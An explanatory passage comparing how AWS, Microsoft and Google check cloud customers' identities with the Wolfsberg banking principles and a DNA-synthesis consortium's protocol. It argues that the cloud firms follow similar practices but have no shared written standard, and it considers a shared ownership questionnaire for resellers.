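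### Whether the cloud companies have a common text

AWS, Microsoft and Google have signed joint documents on subjects other than customer identity checks. In 2021 they and several other companies published the Trusted Cloud Principles, which ask governments to seek data from customers before going to the cloud provider. The principles deal with protecting customers from governments and don't set out how to verify customers' identities.

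Each cloud company has its own sign-up steps and contract for customer checks, and none describes them as a version of a shared protocol. In 2023, the US president's telecommunications advisory committee recommended developing good practices, which suggests that the industry hadn't already agreed on a set. The companies may have exchanged rules in private, as the Wolfsberg banks did before they published anything, but customers and regulators can't hold them to rules they haven't seen.

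| | Global banks | DNA companies | AWS, Microsoft and Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text on customer checks | Wolfsberg principles and questionnaire | Consortium's protocol | Separate company policies |
| What pushed companies to agree | Scandals and conflicting national rules | Fear of misuse and of badly written laws | Little so far |
| How outsiders come under it | Large banks question smaller ones | Open protocol; US research funding from 2027 | Resellers accept the provider's terms |
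| Who can punish a poor check | Bank supervisors | US funding agencies from 2027 | Governments, mainly after a violation |

The large cloud companies' customer checks are therefore better described as similar practices than as a standard. AWS made its sign-up easier in 2026 without breaking any promise to Microsoft or Google, whereas a DNA company that stopped checking customers would breach the protocol. Governments also can't adopt an unwritten standard. In 2022 California told its state university system to consider the consortium's criteria when buying DNA, but it had no similar document to recommend for renting servers.

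The banks' experience suggests that companies would have the strongest reason to write a shared standard when they depend on one another's customer checks. AWS doesn't need Microsoft's customer records to rent out a server, so neither suffers directly when the other checks its customers badly. AWS's relationship with its resellers is closer to correspondent banking, because AWS has to rely on what the resellers know about their customers. A landlord in Malaysia whose tenant rents out AI chips has to rely on the tenant in the same way.

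The November 2026 rule gives all of those companies a reason to ask about customers' ultimate parents. A reseller that works with all three hyperscalers could have to answer three sets of questions about the same customers, much as a small bank once did for its correspondents. A shared questionnaire would save the reseller work. Competition lawyers would want to review the questionnaire, but Aiolfi and Bauer argue that agreements against crime shouldn't break antitrust law and that independent observers can ease antitrust concerns. The companies could ask the same ownership questions and still disagree about whom to refuse.
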